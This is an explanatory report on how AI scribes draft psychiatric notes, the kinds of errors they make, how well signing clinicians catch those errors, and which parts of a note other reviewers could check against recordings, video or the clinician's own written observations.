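# Checking AI-written mental health notes without relying on the clinician who signs them

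## How are AI-written mental health notes made, and who checks them now?

An AI scribe is software that records a conversation between a clinician and a patient, transcribes it, and drafts the clinical note with a language model. It is also called an ambient scribe or, usually in the UK, ambient voice technology (AVT). Psychiatrists and therapists, like other clinicians, use scribes because writing notes takes hours, often after work. The drafts contain mistakes, and the standard safeguard is for the clinician to read, correct and sign them. This relies on one person, who is usually busy, to notice the mistakes. Hospitals, vendors and regulators can also check the notes or the software that produces them, but it is much less clear how far their checks could replace the clinician's.

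### From recording to record

In an invented appointment, Maya, who is 29 and has depression, sees her psychiatrist for a half-hour follow-up. Her mother sits in for the first ten minutes. Maya stopped one antidepressant, sertraline, because it upset her stomach, and has now taken another, mirtazapine, for six weeks. She says she has mostly stopped lying awake worrying. She mentions two days last month when she felt "wired" and slept three hours a night. Her mother mentions having had panic attacks in her own twenties. The psychiatrist does not ask about suicidal thoughts.

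The psychiatrist first asks Maya's permission to record, then starts the scribe on a phone or computer. *Transforming Psychiatric Documentation* (Buckley, 2026), a guide for hospital psychiatrists, describes the steps that commercial products share. The software records the conversation, transcribes it and drafts a note under standard headings, and the psychiatrist then edits and signs the note. Many products also pull medication lists and lab results from the patient's chart.

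Errors can enter at every intermediate step. *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI scribe on six simulated interviews at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Whisper, a speech-recognition model, transcribed each interview. The software then split the transcript into segments of about five minutes, and the language model GPT-4 condensed each segment to its medical content. Finally, the software joined these summaries and sorted the result into the fields of a template.

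Transcription alone had an error rate of 9.4%, or roughly 250 wrong, missing or extra words in an average interview of about 2,700 words. Some of these errors mattered, as when a patient correctly spelled "radio" backward, a test of concentration, but the transcript had only three of the five letters right, so the patient appeared to have failed. Elsewhere, "months" became "years", and a breakup from around the start of the patient's depression moved years into the past. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are far stronger, so the error rates are a poor guide to products on sale now, but the steps still follow the order Buckley describes.

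Maya's psychiatrist receives the draft note. Once the psychiatrist approves it, it becomes the signed note and enters Maya's medical record, where other people rely on it. An emergency doctor who has never met Maya may read it. Her insurer may use it to decide whether the visit justifies the bill. If she came to harm, a court would treat it as evidence of what the psychiatrist asked and did. Maya can read it too, since in the US the 21st Century Cures Act gives patients direct access to their notes. In *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice*, Roth and Ayers (2026) also count the psychiatrist as a reader, because composing a note is part of how a clinician works out what is going on. Of these readers, only Maya and the psychiatrist were present at the visit.

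### The parts of a psychiatric note

The history covers what the patient reports about symptoms, treatment and life since the last visit. Patients and relatives say nearly all of this aloud, so the recording contains the evidence for it.

A scribe is much less suited to the mental status examination, which is the clinician's description of the patient's appearance, behaviour, speech, mood and thinking during the appointment. A physician examining a chest may say "lungs clear" aloud, and the scribe can transcribe that. Psychiatrists, as Roth and Ayers point out, do not usually narrate their findings, partly because doing so could damage rapport. The software therefore has to infer them from the transcript, and it puts these inferences in a section where readers expect direct observation. In the Charité test, it filled in findings about the patients' movements, which a transcript cannot show,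 and got many of them wrong.

A risk statement records what the clinician learned about suicide, self-harm and danger to others. It may be a single line, and its wording matters a lot. "Denies suicidal ideation" implies that the clinician asked about suicidal thoughts and the patient said no. "Does not endorse suicidal ideation" leaves open whether anyone asked, and Roth and Ayers explain that a psychiatrist may choose it for that reason.

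The assessment and plan set out the diagnosis, the reasoning behind it and what happens next. If Maya's psychiatrist sums all this up for her at the end of the visit, the scribe can record it. If the psychiatrist leaves part of it unsaid, the scribe may add a diagnosis or rationale that nobody put forward.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose the scribe gets four things wrong in Maya's draft.

| Error | Definition | In Maya's draft |
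|---|---|---|
| Omission | Something established in the appointment that the note should contain and does not | Nothing about the two "wired" days, a possible sign of bipolar disorder |
| Fabrication (or "hallucination") | A statement with no basis in the appointment | "Denies suicidal ideation", though nobody asked |
| Changed meaning | A statement that starts from something real and alters its sense | "Lies awake worrying", though she said this had mostly stopped |
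| Wrong attribution | Something real, placed under the wrong person | "History of panic attacks", which were her mother's |

Real scribes make all of these errors. Omissions stood out in the Charité test. On a 209-item checklist, the software's reports missed an average of 33.5 items per interview, compared with 6.3 for the reports the interviewers wrote themselves.

The clearest examples of fabrication come from general medicine. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and found at least one verified failure in about a third of the notes. Two of the products recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. Software that infers a mental status examination from a transcript could make the same error, though Fox and colleagues did not test psychiatric appointments.

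Buckley gives an example of a summary that changes a patient's meaning. The patient says "I sometimes wonder if life is worth it", and the summary reports active suicidal ideation, meaning current thoughts of killing oneself. The Charité software made a less alarming mistake of the same kind. A patient had switched to mirtazapine for depression and happened to sleep better on it, but the report gave sleep problems as the reason for the prescription.

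Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed comments that clinicians at a large US hospital system submitted about their drafts. Of the safety-related comments, 37 (9.5%) were about wrong attribution. These described mix-ups over who had said what or who was present, including confusion between the histories of patients and their caregivers. The same confusion could easily arise in mental health appointments, because a parent or partner often joins them.

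These classes can be hard to tell apart. If Maya had talked happily about her plans for the summer, one reviewer might call "denies suicidal ideation" a fabrication and another might call it a careless inference. Roth and Ayers think a scribe working from a transcript will probably instead leave out any line about suicide when nobody raised the subject. They base this prediction on clinical experience and offer no measurements. The false denial looks more dangerous to the patient than the omission, because a colleague who reads "denies" has less reason to ask about suicide than one who finds no risk statement.

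An error's severity is separate from its type. An error is severe if it could plausibly change care or safety, as the false denial could. "Metazapine" for mirtazapine, a real error from the Charité transcripts, is probably not severe, because a psychiatrist or pharmacist would recognise the drug.

Clinicians also make errors. In one Charité interview, the physician recorded that the patient had remembered all three words in a memory test. The patient had not, and the software's report recorded this correctly.

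### How widely clinicians use scribes

The best figure for psychiatry comes from the American Psychiatric Association's *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026), a survey of more than 2,000 practising members in the US and Canada in January 2026. In the results, which the association corrected in June, 20% used AI for clinical note-taking and 40% had not used AI in their practice. The 20% may include psychiatrists who used AI in other ways than ambient scribes, such as pasting rough notes into a chatbot, so it is better read as an upper limit on scribe use among respondents at the time.

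For psychologists, the only figures cover AI use in general, not note-writing specifically. KPBS (2025) reported that 56% of psychologists in an American Psychological Association survey used AI tools in their practices, up from 29% a year earlier. Uses included scribes, emails and homework assignments for patients. *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students* (Vernmark and Andersson, 2026) found that 30.5% of respondents used generative AI at work daily or weekly, most commonly to look things up.

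The British evidence consists of reports on individual rollouts, and adoption is uneven. According to Healthcare Management's *Hertfordshire trust to roll out ambient voice technology*, one NHS trust is giving an AI scribe to more than 1,000 clinicians after a pilot in community and mental health services. HTN's *Ambient voice pilot launches at Midlands Partnership University* (2026) describes a six-week trial with 40 clinicians, some of them in mental health. Gloucestershire Health and Care NHS Foundation Trust identified no such product in use when it answered a request for information. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *RCPsych and NHS England to develop guidance on use of Ambient Voice* (2026) reports that use is expanding rapidly across the NHS, with little guidance specific to mental health. The college and NHS England promised to publish such guidance by September 2026. Buckley reports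 that some American hospitals allow scribes in their medical services but forbid them in psychiatry.

### Who checks now

Nearly everyone involved says the clinician who signs the note is the one who checks it. Buckley reminds psychiatrists that they remain responsible for their documentation whatever the software does. At the Hertfordshire trust, clinicians review and approve every document before it enters the record. Accurx, the trust's supplier, writes in *Beyond the hype*, a paper on scribes in mental health, that the clinician "remains ultimately accountable" for accuracy. In the US, Medical Economics (2026) reported that most scribe contracts require the physician to sign off on all output and include broad disclaimers of liability. Roth and Ayers read American malpractice law as also putting full responsibility on the signer.

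Under the rule, Maya's psychiatrist has to catch a false line that looks like routine wording, a missing detail, a wrong tense and somebody else's panic attacks, perhaps while the next patient is waiting. Workload may affect which clinicians face this task. In The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker and union steward at the American health system Kaiser Permanente, said that managers frequently recommend the company's scribe to colleagues under investigation for late notes. If her account is typical, managers push scribes hardest on the clinicians who have the least time to check the notes.

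### Where else a check could sit

In this report, a safety net is a check that an institution, vendor, purchaser or regulator runs to catch errors that the signing clinician misses. It can take place at several points in the life of a note.

A hospital or regulator can examine the product before purchase. NHS England did this in a limited way in January 2026. According to Healthcare Management's *Ambient voice technologies*, it published a registry of 19 suppliers that self-certify that they meet required standards on clinical safety, technology and data protection.

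Before the clinician signs the draft, a second person or AI system can compare it with the transcript. Either could flag the denial in Maya's note, because the transcript contains no question about suicide.

After a psychiatrist signs a note, a reviewer can compare it with the recording if the recording still exists. Buckley's sample consent script includes a promise to patients that recordings will later be deleted, so the review must happen before then. If the reviewer finds an error, the psychiatrist can still amend the record.

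An institution can also look across many notes for patterns that can't be seen in a single note. Dai and colleagues used clinicians' comments to do this, and Fox and colleagues counted failures.

Some of these checks correct a particular patient's note, and others only measure the system or help to improve it. Fox and colleagues verified 618 findings of error, but they used recorded and scripted consultations, so there was no real patient's record to correct. The value of their work depends on what buyers and vendors do with it. A vendor that learns its scribe guesses at patients' movements can have it leave those fields blank in future, but that doesn't correct the notes clinicians have already signed.

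Auditing a sample of notes can measure how often errors occur while correcting few of them. Suppose a clinic produces 5,000 notes a month, 2% of them contain a severe error, and an auditor reads a random 50. The auditor can expect to find one of the 100 seriously wrong notes. Over a year of such samples, the clinic would get a rough idea of its error rate, but about 99 patients a month would keep a wrong note. Checking every draft before signature might well fix Maya's note that same afternoon, but unless someone tallies what the check flags, the clinic will not find out how often its scribe records a denial the patient never made.

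## How well do clinicians catch errors in AI drafts?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which primary care physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Biro and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) asked 20 physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to respond to 18 simulated patient-portal messages. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained seeded errors, which researchers insert deliberately to measure how often people find them.

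Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and only one physician dealt with all four. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others must have edited it and still left the error in. Hospitals can easily count edits, but that count doesn't show whether the errors were corrected.

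The experiment may understate how well clinicians catch errors. The physicians had never met these patients, and nobody would be harmed if they were careless. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real pilots, clinicians used few AI-drafted replies and had to edit nearly all of those they used. On the other hand, Biro's physicians could compare the draft with the patient's message. A psychiatrist signing a scribe's note can check it only against memory, unless the product keeps a transcript and the psychiatrist opens it.

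Nobody seems to have measured how well clinicians catch errors in a scribe's draft of an appointment they have just held. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) collected the published figures they could find on how well people detect errors in clinical text, and none covers this task. In one study they cite, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8% of the words missing from reports, and individual scores ranged from 42% to 92%. Both tasks are probably easier than checking a scribe's note from memory.

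In their audit of three scribes, Fox and colleagues report a vendor's study in which clinicians reviewing the vendor's AI-written notes unaided found errors in 6.2% of them, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. This gap may overstate how many faulty notes the clinicians missed. The vendor deliberately chose two methods of different sensitivity, and some of the gap may come from the software flagging things a clinician would reasonably accept.

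### What clinicians change before they sign

Most clinicians edit their drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe for two months in 2024. None of them was a psychiatrist. In the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing figures, the physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The amount of editing varied widely, with one physician changing 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%.

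An unedited note may have needed no changes. The same physicians rated 356 of their drafts for errors and had no concerns about roughly two-thirds of them. They judged that 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. A milder error listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. So physicians can find errors when asked to look, although their ratings omit any errors they missed.

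*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) grouped 207 clinicians by how they edited AI drafts. Only four left their drafts essentially unchanged, 28 (13.5%) made very large changes, and the rest made moderate changes.

Much of this editing concerns clinical facts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) classified 713 edits in 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30% and medications in 27%, while only 7% concerned tone or certainty. Two of the 200 notes came from psychiatry, and the researchers sampled only notes that someone had edited.

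Interviews with 30 clinicians at the same health system give a better idea of what clinicians are trying to fix (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*). One draft had attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Several clinicians put back negative answers, because the scribe tended to record a screening question only when the patient said yes. This omission would be a serious nuisance in psychiatry, where the note needs to show that the psychiatrist asked about suicidal thoughts even if the answer is no. A psychiatry participant called the drafts of the assessment and plan "severely lacking", because the work depends on "reading between the lines".

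Clinicians' edits do not always improve a draft. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) searched drafts and signed notes for 251 terms that earlier research had classed as stigmatising. About 21% of draft sections contained at least one, and the share rose after editing because clinicians added such terms more often than they removed them. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians also add expressions of uncertainty more often than they remove them. These edits may well be corrections, since clinicians in the Irvine interviews complained that they would say "possibly" and the scribe would write down a firm diagnosis.

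A more basic limitation of these editing studies is that they compare the draft with the signed note. An error the clinician misses appears in both, so the comparison cannot reveal it.

There is little data on how long review takes. If editing a draft took four or five minutes, a psychiatrist with 14 appointments a day would spend about an hour editing.

Physicians disagree about whether the time AI scribes save is worth the editing they require. Shah, Crowell and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, interviewed 22 physicians at Stanford in spring 2024, none of them psychiatrists. One said that the scribe saved five minutes on a half-hour visit, and another said that editing made the work slower than before. Most comments about time were positive, but 28 of the 33 about accuracy and 16 of the 21 about completeness were negative. The product was an early version,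 so those complaints may not apply to current scribes. Still, these physicians knew that the drafts were unreliable, whereas 90% of the participants in Biro's experiment called the drafts trustworthy.

### Why errors get through

Some errors are easy to catch because they read badly. One physician in Shah's study described correcting misheard words "because it sounds funny". In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch-speaking cardiologists describe a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", or plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. They also caught a line advising a patient to continue chemotherapy, which is advice a cardiologist would not usually give.

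"Denies suicidal ideation" sounds normal. Maya's psychiatrist has probably written it hundreds of times, usually accurately. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, gave similar examples from general medicine in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*. Speech recognition can confuse "do" with "don't", and the sentence reads naturally either way. When a patient said she could try eating more meat, Andrews's own AI scribe recorded that the patient was vegetarian.

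Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces and to stop looking for evidence against it. In a related problem, automation complacency, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their experiment may have become less alert because most of the drafts were fine.

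If so, real scribes could be harder to check than Biro's messages. More than one in five drafts in the experiment were faulty (four of 18), while physicians at UC Davis found a potentially serious error in about one draft in 19. A clinician there would read many more sound notes between serious errors. A better scribe would make errors rarer still, so clinicians might catch a smaller share of those that remained.

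The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* demonstrates automation bias more directly. Participants made far fewer errors when the software correctly warned them about unsafe prescriptions, but some missed errors it didn't flag, and others followed warnings that were wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* argues that psychologists face the same risk, but its clearest evidence also comes from medicine, in a randomised study where incorrect AI output swayed physicians' diagnoses.

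Clinicians would probably name time pressure first as the reason they miss errors. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* lists it among the conditions that strengthen automation bias, along with rare problems and screens that make acceptance the default. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds multitasking and reaching the end of a shift. In the prescribing experiment, however, neither interruptions nor harder tasks made participants more prone to automation bias. This doesn't rule out time pressure as a cause, because being interrupted in an experiment is different from running 40 minutes late. But it suggests that a quiet half-hour for reviewing notes might help less than expected.

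Clinicians may not get the half-hour anyway. In *Beyond human ears*, Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) cite a study in which scribes saved only 34 seconds per note, and they warn that health systems may schedule more patients because they expect time savings that don't occur.

Memory also fades between the appointment and the review. At UC Davis, physicians rated their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of the ratings came at least 21 hours after. These ratings were for a study, and the physicians may have signed the notes sooner, but a similar delay before signing seems plausible in a busy clinic. By the evening, Maya's psychiatrist may have seen eight more patients and asked most of them about suicidal thoughts. The draft says Maya denied having any, and the psychiatrist could easily misremember asking her. This is a guess, but it would be simple to test by having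 clinicians review seeded drafts after different delays.

Fox and colleagues point out that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, at roughly a quarter to a third of each, even though omissions ought to be the hardest errors to catch. The psychiatrist can notice the false denial by doubting a sentence on the page, but has to remember Maya's two "wired" days without any prompt to notice that they are missing.

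That comparison is weak because the whole experiment had only four seeded errors. The task may also have made omissions unusually easy to spot. A physician who had just read a parent's description of a very sick child could see that the reply didn't address half of it, but a psychiatrist reading a scribe's note has no such description to compare it with. If the result does hold for notes, it would count in the clinician's favour, because automated checkers are much worse at finding omissions than at finding false statements.

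Topaz and colleagues want clinicians to be trained in the common error patterns and a systematic way of checking for them, and Guo and colleagues recommend a standard review checklist. Both would be easy to try, but past results are discouraging. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that the measures researchers had tested against over-reliance, including ones that encouraged people to verify the software's output, had little success.

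### The case for keeping the clinician's review

The clinician's review is still useful. The clinician was in the room and can confirm things that no recording contains, such as how Maya looked and moved. In the editing studies, clinicians corrected drug doses, removed relatives' illnesses from notes and restored answers the scribe had left out. An outside reviewer would need the recording or transcript to do much of this. The clinician's review also covers every note, in principle, and happens before anyone else relies on the note.

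Relying on the clinician's signature also costs a hospital very little, because it needs no extra reviewers and no archive of recordings. The burden falls mostly on the clinician's time, which may be partly why institutions find the arrangement so attractive.

Clinicians who miss most errors can still correct many notes, because they review every note they sign. In the clinic imagined earlier, 100 notes a month are seriously wrong. If clinicians there caught a third of the errors, as Biro's physicians did with their messages, they would correct about 33 of those notes before signing. The auditor with a random sample could expect to find one. The one-third figure comes from 20 primary care physicians answering messages from strangers, and psychiatrists reviewing notes of their own appointments could do much better or somewhat worse. But a clinic that dropped the clinician's review and relied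 on the auditor would almost certainly end up with more wrong notes.

The other 67 notes would enter the record with a clinician's signature, and an emergency doctor reading one could not easily tell it from a correct note.

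## Which parts of the note can someone else check?

Whether someone else can check a statement in the note depends on the evidence behind it. A reviewer with the audio recording can check whether Maya's psychiatrist asked about suicidal thoughts, but not whether Maya made eye contact. A scribe's draft contains both kinds of statement, and a reader can't tell them apart by their wording.

### Reporting, inferring and reasoning

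Roth and Ayers argue that an AI scribe reports the history, infers the mental status examination and may generate its own reasoning for the assessment and plan.

These distinctions depend on what each section claims and what evidence the software had for the claim, not on how the software works. Two products could produce identical notes even if one generates the whole note in a single pass and the other uses a separate model for each section. A hospital can therefore apply these distinctions without seeing a vendor's code.

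Roth and Ayers' main concern about the assessment and plan is that the psychiatrist may read a plausible diagnosis before forming an independent view and then stop looking for alternatives. They infer this from research on automation bias and say that nobody has tested it with AI-drafted psychiatric notes.

The scheme is a better guide to how easily someone can check a section than to how many errors the section will contain. In the Charité test, Gülegen and colleagues compared each section of the reports with the audio. The scribe got 88% of the medication items right, compared with 95% for the interviewers' own reports. On psychopathology, which covers much of the same material as a mental status examination, the scribe scored 74% and the interviewers' reports 96%. But the scribe did even worse on current complaints, at 60%, although the patients had described these aloud.

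Newer models show no consistent pattern either. In the simulated encounters of *MentalHospital* (2026), GPT-5.5's notes covered 66% of the mental status findings and 55% of the patient's main complaint, while DeepSeek-v4-Pro's covered 44% and 60%, respectively. Anyone with the audio can find a missing complaint, but they can't use it to detect a mistake about how the patient moved.

### What a reviewer can compare the note with

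A reference standard is the source a reviewer checks a note against for errors. For much of a psychiatric note, this is the recording, if it still exists. The reviewer may be a person or an automated checker, which is a second AI system that compares the note with the transcript.

| Part of the note | Reference standard | Who could check it | What is lost if the clinician does not |
|---|---|---|---|
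| Reported history | The recording | A trained reviewer, an automated checker or the patient | Which details mattered, and wording the clinician would have chosen with care |
| Medication | The recording, plus prescribing and pharmacy records | A pharmacist, a trained reviewer or an automated checker | Reasons for a change that nobody said aloud |
| Suicide-risk statement | The recording, for the questions and answers | A reviewer with mental health training; an automated checker for a denial with no question behind it | Whether the answer was believable, and any risk the clinician weighed silently |
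| Speech and thought process | The audio for pace and tone, the transcript for how ideas connect | A psychiatrist or psychologist, preferably listening to the audio | Comparison with how this patient usually talks |
| Appearance and eye contact | The clinician's own observation, or video | Someone else who was in the room, or a reviewer with video | Nearly everything, if there is no video |
| Diagnosis and plan | The recording for what the clinician said; otherwise the clinician's own reasoning | A reviewer for the spoken part; another psychiatrist can offer a second opinion on the rest | Unspoken reasoning, and knowledge of the patient from earlier visits |

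Reported history is the easiest part for someone else to check, though a reviewer should have the audio as well as the transcript. If the software attributed Maya's mother's words to Maya, the transcript will contain the same mistake as the note.

Some of a mental status examination is also reported history. *From observation to evidence* describes the examination as mostly signs that the examiner observes, but patients report their own mood, thoughts and perceptions. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), eight psychiatrists in Dubai took part in a focus group after trying a scribe on simulated patients. One had asked a patient about hearing voices, and the scribe wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". A reviewer can check that by listening to the recording for the question and its answer.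 Another psychiatrist's scribe described the patient's affect, or visible emotional state, as "euphoric" when it wasn't, which would be much harder to check from the audio.

Transcripts can be very informative about suicide risk if somebody asked the right questions. In *ADAPTS*, Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026) had language models rate 204 recorded interviews on standard depression and anxiety scales. On the suicide item, the best model differed from the human ratings by an average of about 0.1 points on a scale that typically runs from 0 to 4. The researchers work for the company developing the system. Most patients in the larger of the two datasets also had only mild depressive symptoms, so many may have scored zero, which makes agreement easier. The interviewers followed protocols that cover suicide. Maya's appointment would give a reviewer much less to go on, enough to strike out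 the false denial but not to replace it with a finding.

Chen, Horga and Escola (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk*, similarly found that accuracy depended on the interviewer's questions. They gave a model transcripts of interviews with people at high risk of schizophrenia. When the interviewer had asked systematically about symptoms, the model rated symptoms that patients report more accurately than symptoms that clinicians observe. In open-ended interviews, which are probably closer to a routine appointment, it was not clearly more accurate on reported symptoms, because patients often hadn't mentioned them.

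Speech and thought process are harder to classify. Roth and Ayers think that a transcript alone can show when a patient's thinking wanders from the point, while detecting a flat or trembling voice requires the audio. The evidence on transcripts is less encouraging than they suggest. Chen's model overestimated how disorganised patients' thinking was, and the Charité scribe reported "flight of ideas", rapid jumping between topics, in a patient whose interviewer had recorded slightly slowed thinking. Transcription errors may partly explain these results, since dropped words can make anyone look disorganised. A psychiatrist listening to the audio might do much better, but neither study tested this.

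Diagnosis poses a different problem because outside experts disagree with each other. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, an international survey, two clinicians assessing the same written case agreed on the diagnosis about half the time. If a reviewer reads about Maya's two "wired" days and suspects bipolar disorder, that is worth raising with her psychiatrist, but it doesn't show that a diagnosis of depression is wrong. The psychiatrist may have considered bipolar disorder and rejected it because of something Maya said two years ago.

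An outsider can also miss an important change of wording. Roth and Ayers give the example of a psychiatrist who would write "cluster B traits", a looser term than "borderline personality disorder", because the patient is still coming to terms with the diagnosis. If the scribe writes "borderline personality disorder" instead, a reviewer sees a more precise term and no mistake. The psychiatrist may not notice either, because nobody said aloud which term to use.

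### When reviewers have the whole source

Reviewers can disagree about errors even when the source is a short written text. Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, took 63 notes by 19 psychiatrists at a German hospital, translated them into English and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them in language patients could follow. Three psychiatrists then compared the rewrites with the originals. They sorted the errors into five types:

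- **Clinical misinterpretation.** "No suicidality" became a statement that the patient expressed no suicidal thoughts, which leaves out intentions and behaviour.
- **Attribution.** A patient's difficulty setting boundaries with her mother became her father's difficulty.
- **Content distortion.** The original mentioned that a doctor was going on holiday, and the model added that this "may impact their ongoing care".
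- **Abbreviation and terminology.** In a prescription for an antidepressant, "n3" meant the package size. The model turned it into "three times a day".
- **Structure and syntax.** A patient who had been harming themselves with paracetamol had stopped taking it. The rewrite read as though they had given up a prescribed medicine.

All three psychiatrists coded the same 20 rewrites and found 134 errors. Speculative additions made up 41% of the errors and appeared in 19 of the 20 rewrites. The psychiatrists found no omissions, which the researchers attribute partly to a prompt that stressed keeping all the content.

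The error rate is weak evidence about scribes on sale now, because GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model and it was asked for empathetic language, which invites embellishment. The disagreement between reviewers is more relevant. Their agreement score was 0.64, below the usual minimum of 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The reviewers were psychiatrists comparing notes averaging 88 words with rewrites averaging 122. Checking a scribe's note against a half-hour recording is a longer and messier job.

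A reviewer who checked the note sentence by sentence would also miss the error in the paracetamol example. The patient had stopped taking paracetamol, so the sentence is literally true, and the reviewer would have to know why that mattered to see the error.

### A wrong observation and a plan that fits it

Roth and Ayers describe how a wrong observation can make an inadequate plan look justified. In their example, a patient's depression is getting worse, and a psychiatrist would see physical signs such as slowed movement, but the patient still answers questions coherently. The scribe works only from those answers and writes "normal psychomotor activity", meaning that the patient moved and responded at an ordinary pace. It then drafts an assessment that fits this finding, with the patient continuing as an outpatient. Because the examination and the plan support each other, the psychiatrist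 may sign a plan that is too weak for the patient's condition.

Suppose an auditor compares this note with the recording. The auditor hears coherent answers and nothing that contradicts "normal psychomotor activity", and the plan follows sensibly from the examination. An automated checker with the transcript would also find no contradiction. To find the error, either would need to know how the patient moved, and the recording doesn't contain that.

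A strict reviewer could still object that the recording doesn't support the statement. That would be correct, but the same is true of every accurate observation that the psychiatrist made but did not say aloud. An outside reviewer can therefore identify observations that need confirming, but has to ask the psychiatrist whether they are true.

The audio may sometimes contain a hint. Vail and colleagues note that patients with psychomotor slowing can take a long time to answer. Their software removes long silences before transcribing so that the speech recogniser doesn't invent words to fill them. A reviewer who listened to the original audio might therefore become suspicious on hearing long pauses that the transcript doesn't show.

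The Charité scribe made the opposite mistake. In both psychopathology sections that Gülegen and colleagues print, it described psychomotor activity as slowed where the interviewer had written "normal". Both patients were depressed, so the software may have filled in what is typical of depression. The researchers marked "slowed" as an error, presumably because they trusted what the interviewer wrote. Their reference standard was the audio, which can't confirm "normal" either.

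Occasionally someone else can supply the missing observation. A ward nurse or trainee may have been in the room, and Maya's mother saw the first ten minutes of her appointment. But in most outpatient appointments, the patient is the only other witness.

### Would video change the answer?

Video would help with some of this. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, recorded pharmacists taking simulated medication histories through camera glasses. Their scribe got 98% of 2,160 details right with video and 81% with audio alone. Omissions fell from 358 to 10. Accuracy rose most for the strength and form of each medicine, from 28% to 97%, presumably because these were printed on the packet and often not read aloud. False statements fell from 52 to 36, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

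Reading a label is much easier than judging how a depressed person moves. The closest psychiatric evidence comes from *A novel approach to depression detection using POV glasses and machine learning* (Kayış, Çelik and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians wore camera glasses while interviewing 44 patients with depression and 41 healthy volunteers, and software measured 15 features of behaviour and speech. Together, these features separated the groups with 84.7% accuracy. Individually, only smiling, happy expressions and looking at the interviewer differed clearly between the groups, while head movement, the closest measure of psychomotor slowing, did not.

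The task in that study, telling depressed people from healthy ones, was also easier than a mental status examination, which describes how one patient behaved at one appointment. The researchers excluded anyone who was taking psychiatric medication or had recently taken it, which would rule out Maya and probably most patients at follow-up appointments.

Roth and Ayers expect better sensors to solve only half the problem, because the software's findings would still be inferences presented as observations, and more plausible inferences may be harder to question. This is a good reason to tell readers where a finding came from, but a weaker reason to think nobody else could check it, since another psychiatrist could watch the video. Roth and Ayers also acknowledge that clinicians' own mental status examinations are not very reliable, so a reviewable video might sometimes be better evidence than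 the psychiatrist's memory. The video would still miss some things, such as the smell of alcohol, and many patients might understandably refuse to be filmed.

### Writing down observations first

A simpler option is for the clinician to record what they saw before reading the draft. Roth and Ayers recommend recording appearance, eye contact, movement and odour as soon as possible after the appointment. In their example, the psychiatrist would record the patient's movement as "slowed" and then open a draft that described it as "normal". The psychiatrist would see the contradiction, and an auditor or automated checker could find it too.

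Other people can use the clinician's entry as a reference standard for the draft and check that the signed note agrees with it, but they still can't check whether the entry itself is accurate. The clinician also has to do the observing and the writing, although writing a few words from fresh memory is a much smaller task than searching a finished note for mistakes.

Corti's *Ambient AI in psychiatry and psychology*, a guide from a company that sells scribe technology, describes a workflow in which the clinician restarts the recording after the patient leaves and dictates the mental status observations, which the software adds to the note. If someone keeps the dictation, a reviewer can compare the note with it. Corti offers no figures on whether this reduces errors.

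One of the Dubai psychiatrists instead began describing the patient's behaviour aloud during the appointment, saying, for example, "I can see that you're fidgeting". This puts the observation in the recording, but it could make an anxious patient more self-conscious. Roth and Ayers also suggest saying the assessment and plan aloud at the end, which seems more natural because most patients want to know them.

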